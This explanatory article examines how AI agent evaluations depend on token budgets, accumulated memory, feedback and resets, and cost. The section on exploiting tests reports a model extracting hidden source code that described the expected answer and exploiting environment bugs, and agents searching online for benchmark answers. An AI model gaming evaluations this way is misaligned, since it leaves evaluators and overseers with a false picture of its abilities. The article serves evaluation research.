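METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model would complete with a given probability, usually 50%. METR (2026) estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths, giving each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks. The calculation uses the success rate over all attempts at a task, so it treats attempts as repeated samples and doesn't measure improvement from one attempt to the next.

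AISI found in *More compute, more capability* that time horizons depend heavily on the token budget. Its tests of cyber skills had previously allowed 2.5 million tokens per task. Raising the limit to 50 million increased the leading models' estimated horizon, at an 80% success rate, from about 2 hours to 14. The upward trend in horizons across models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

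The main reason is that longer tasks need more tokens, so a limit cuts off the longest tasks first. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, an agent has to complete 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether the same is true in other fields. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with up to 100 tasks each. All the models used the same simple harness, which replaced earlier context with a summary once the context exceeded 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but the run ended early if the model kept submitting the same answer. The table shows how much the average score rose from the largest budget in common use to the limit in these experiments.

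| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath, mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

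The small gains on the two software benchmarks partly reflect budgets that were already large. AISI reports a rise of about 25% on the same benchmarks when the budget grew from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench, by contrast, usually has a tiny budget, and a budget 625 times as large still hardly helped. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and has a margin of ±11.0 points.

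Newer models usually gained more from large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more reliably. Testing with a fixed budget can therefore understate a new model's ability by more than it understated the old one's. However, AISI also notes that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives a reason to expect an upper limit, finding that extra tokens bring diminishing returns and that performance levelled off in every release period studied. Models trained with more computation also scored higher at any token budget, so a weak model can't catch up with the best ones just by using more tokens. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks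 and found that a higher reasoning setting even lowered accuracy in most of its comparisons.

A test that runs until performance levels off is much more informative than a shorter one, but it is hard to know in advance how long that will take. All six models tested on HealthBench levelled off within 16,000 tokens, but all ten tested on AISI's set of short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. A plateau also applies only to a particular combination of model and harness. AdA stopped improving after 13 trials, but kept improving for longer once DeepMind retrained it on longer episodes. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 with the same weights and a different harness.

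### When accumulated memory lowers performance

Experience can also make an agent less reliable. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgingBench, which measures how well an agent remembers facts over a long period of use. A program generates 50 sessions, about 122,000 tokens in total, containing facts such as a user's budget or a decision about a project. Later sessions change some of these facts and add similar ones about other people or projects. At ten checkpoints between session 8 and session 50, the agent answers questions from memory, and a program checks its answers.

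Accuracy generally fell over the 50 sessions, even though the models' weights stayed fixed. Zhu and colleagues distinguish four causes. In *compression*, the agent loses a fact when it rewrites or shortens its memory. In *interference*, it still has the fact but answers with a similar one. In *revision* failures, it gives an old value after the fact has changed. In *maintenance* failures, it loses facts because of an operational change, such as a new model taking over the memory. The table shows the first three for GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, with four types of memory.

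| Memory | Facts lost from memory | Drop in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the stored transcripts | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| Keeps a running summary | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
| Repeatedly consolidates its contents | 97% | 17 points | 4% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 9% | 3 points | 6% |

A better model improved only the parts of the job that the model did itself. When the agent managed its own notes, it lost 76% of the facts with GPT-4o mini, a much older model, compared with 9% with the newer one. But when the agent searched stored transcripts, interference lowered the score by 37 points with either model, because the search often failed to retrieve the right passage.

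AgingBench's results show a decline from an earlier peak, not that an experienced agent is worse than a new one. The facts appear only in the earlier sessions, so an agent without memory could at best guess at them. The decline could still matter a great deal to a customer who relies on a test from session 8. *SCLATE* (2026), which introduces software for training and testing agents over many sessions, does include a comparison with no memory. On its continual-learning benchmark, MetaClaw, every type of memory improved every model's results, though no type was best for all models.

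Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, reports that Romain Froger and colleagues arranged tasks from two existing benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences with no reset in between. Agents could do each task without memories of earlier ones, but they became less reliable as old context, files and mistakes accumulated. This is a more serious objection than AgingBench's, because the agents might have done better with a fresh start. Voss gives no figures for the drop, so its importance is hard to judge. Reinforcement learning on whole sequences of tasks made agents more reliable, even on types of tasks not included in the training, so the problem seems to lie partly in how developers train agents.

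Whether a fresh start helps may depend on how well the agent has been doing. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) includes an experiment with a reset partway through long data analysis sessions. The reset helped on tasks where the agent scored low without it and hurt on tasks where the agent scored high. This may be because a reset removes mistakes from a bad session and useful work from a good one. But if the tasks were grouped using a single uninterrupted run of each, the grouping exaggerates the pattern, because some low scores would be bad luck and a second run would tend to improve on them even without a reset.

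### Feedback and resets that real work lacks

A test can also overstate an agent's ability by giving it help it won't have in real use. McFadyen and colleagues ran every task under two conditions. In one, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, its score), and the run ended once it succeeded. In the other, it was told only that its answer had been saved.

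On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 points with feedback and by 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success. A model that answers a customer's question is seldom told immediately whether its answer is right, so the gains without feedback are closer to what ordinary use would show.

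Even the lower figures come from a lenient scoring rule, a form of pass@k that counts a run as successful if any of its submissions is correct. A user who receives several different answers still has to pick one. Counting only the first or only the last submission lowered success rates on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Rates didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept their correct solutions.

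Resets help in a similar way because they undo damage. In a customer's kitchen, for example, the robot cook's broken pot would make later attempts harder.

AISI describes a score as a lower bound if it is still rising when the test stops. Such a score is a lower bound on what the agent can achieve under the test's conditions, but if those conditions include immediate feedback and a clean start, the agent may do worse in everyday use.

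These objections show that an agent may perform better or worse in use than its test score predicts. The score still isn't an upper limit, because an agent that declines in one setting may improve in another. An evaluator has to vary the experience, the memory and the feedback to find out which will happen.

### When the agent exploits the test

All these comparisons assume that an agent that succeeds in the test did the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that this assumption failed for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task forbade. METR classes both as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

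METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task, of which three are honest successes, two are honest failures and five involve cheating. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 60% if they exclude those attempts and 80% if they count cheating as success.

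Each method makes a questionable assumption. An agent that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the agent credit for a different skill. Excluding the attempt would be reasonable if the agent cheated at random, but doing so left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most for the estimate. That is why the interval for the middle figure reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

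The choice of method determines how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that 11.3 hours would put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, but METR says the company's review didn't change its conclusions.

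An agent that learns from feedback may learn about the scorer instead of the task.

METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so test reports should include that wording too. Reading the logs also helps to catch cheating. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to help inspect logs from four benchmarks and found agents that had searched online for the benchmark's answers instead of solving the task. They also found that one of their own harnesses had leaked data to the agent, and excluded its results. But inspectors find only what they recognise, and an undetected exploit still counts as a success.

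### What better tests cost and what they miss

When experience is measured in tokens, a curve of performance against experience takes little more work to produce than a single score, because the log of one long run records when the agent succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues built their curves this way. The method assumes that an agent behaves the same whatever its budget, but an agent that can track its remaining tokens may rush when few are left. Their curves also can't fall, because each run keeps credit for its best answer, so they would not show the kind of decline that AgingBench measures. A curve over trials can show a decline, but it takes longer to produce because the trials have to run one after another.

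*Stating the memory and feedback conditions* takes only a few sentences. The report should state what the agent kept between trials, when the harness shortened it, whether the agent was told its results and what the resets restored. Testing how much these conditions matter takes far more work. McFadyen and colleagues varied only the feedback, with one harness and one way of summarising context, and still needed 23,880 runs to cover 398 tasks and six models with five runs per condition. On EBR-bench, changing when the harness summarised the record changed most leading models' scores by about as much as practice did. But when METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks and new software in January, the software accounted for a relatively small share of the changes in its estimates.

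*Reporting the cost* lets readers judge whether a higher score is worth paying for. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, less than $2 each. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. Because prices change, reports should also give token counts. Computing costs don't include harm caused by the agents, such as when some agents in the same project booked flights with the wrong credit card.

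Evaluators can use cost to help decide when to stop a test. AISI found that the cost per success first falls as the budget grows, then rises as more of the money goes to runs that can no longer recover. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks once each and uses its whole budget every time. It completes one task with a budget of 1 million tokens per run, six with 5 million and eight with 20 million. That is 10 million tokens per success at the smallest budget, about 8.3 million at the middle one and 25 million at the largest. The 5-million-token budget uses the fewest tokens per success, but an evaluator who stops there misses two tasks that the agent can do.

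*Testing until gains stop* avoids this, but requires a rule for deciding that they have stopped. McFadyen and colleagues calculate

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

where y is the score in percentage points and "cap" is the full token budget. They count a curve as level if g is below 1, which means less than one point of improvement per tenfold increase in tokens. This is a demanding standard for the amount of data. With 100 tasks and five runs each, one extra success in the second half of the budget gives g = 0.66, and two give 1.33. The verdict on a model can therefore depend on a single run out of 500. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs, any extra success at all counts as continued growth.

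A curve can also stay flat for a long time before it rises. An evaluator who counted only complete solutions to The Last Ones and stopped at 20 million tokens would have seen a flat line at zero. Counting completed steps, as AISI does, makes partial progress easier to see.

This remedy is expensive for longer tasks. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. It is trying to define *minimum informative budgets*, beyond which a model no longer solves harder tasks, and to predict results at high budgets from runs with smaller budgets. It has also released optstop, an open-source tool for deciding when to end an evaluation. These methods can save money on tests with a clear trend, but they can't rule out a late jump in performance.

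*Retesting during use* is the only remedy that tests an agent with the experience it has actually had. It can also detect changes that the user doesn't know about. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace a model's weights without telling customers, who keep using the same address. Announced updates can also change the result. In AISI's tests, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

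A model update can also damage what the agent has learned. In AgingBench, one agent with a consolidating memory lost an extra 64 percentage points of its stored facts after another model replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 at session 30. Testing the new model with an empty memory would not have revealed this loss.

A good retest would give the same tasks to two copies of the agent, one with its memory and one without. The evaluator should discard both copies afterward so that the agent in use doesn't learn the test. The tasks should resemble the agent's work as closely as possible. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they replaced direct questions with tasks that depended on the same facts, such as writing an email to the user's gym. Most of the wrong replies still looked complete, so a customer might not have noticed the errors.

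Frequent retesting takes more staff and computing time than evaluators have. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR measures some models only after a long delay and others not at all, even though it tests each model only in its general form. Agents that learn in use would need far more tests, because two copies of the same model can have different memories after a month with different customers. Each result would also start to go out of date as soon as the agent was used again.
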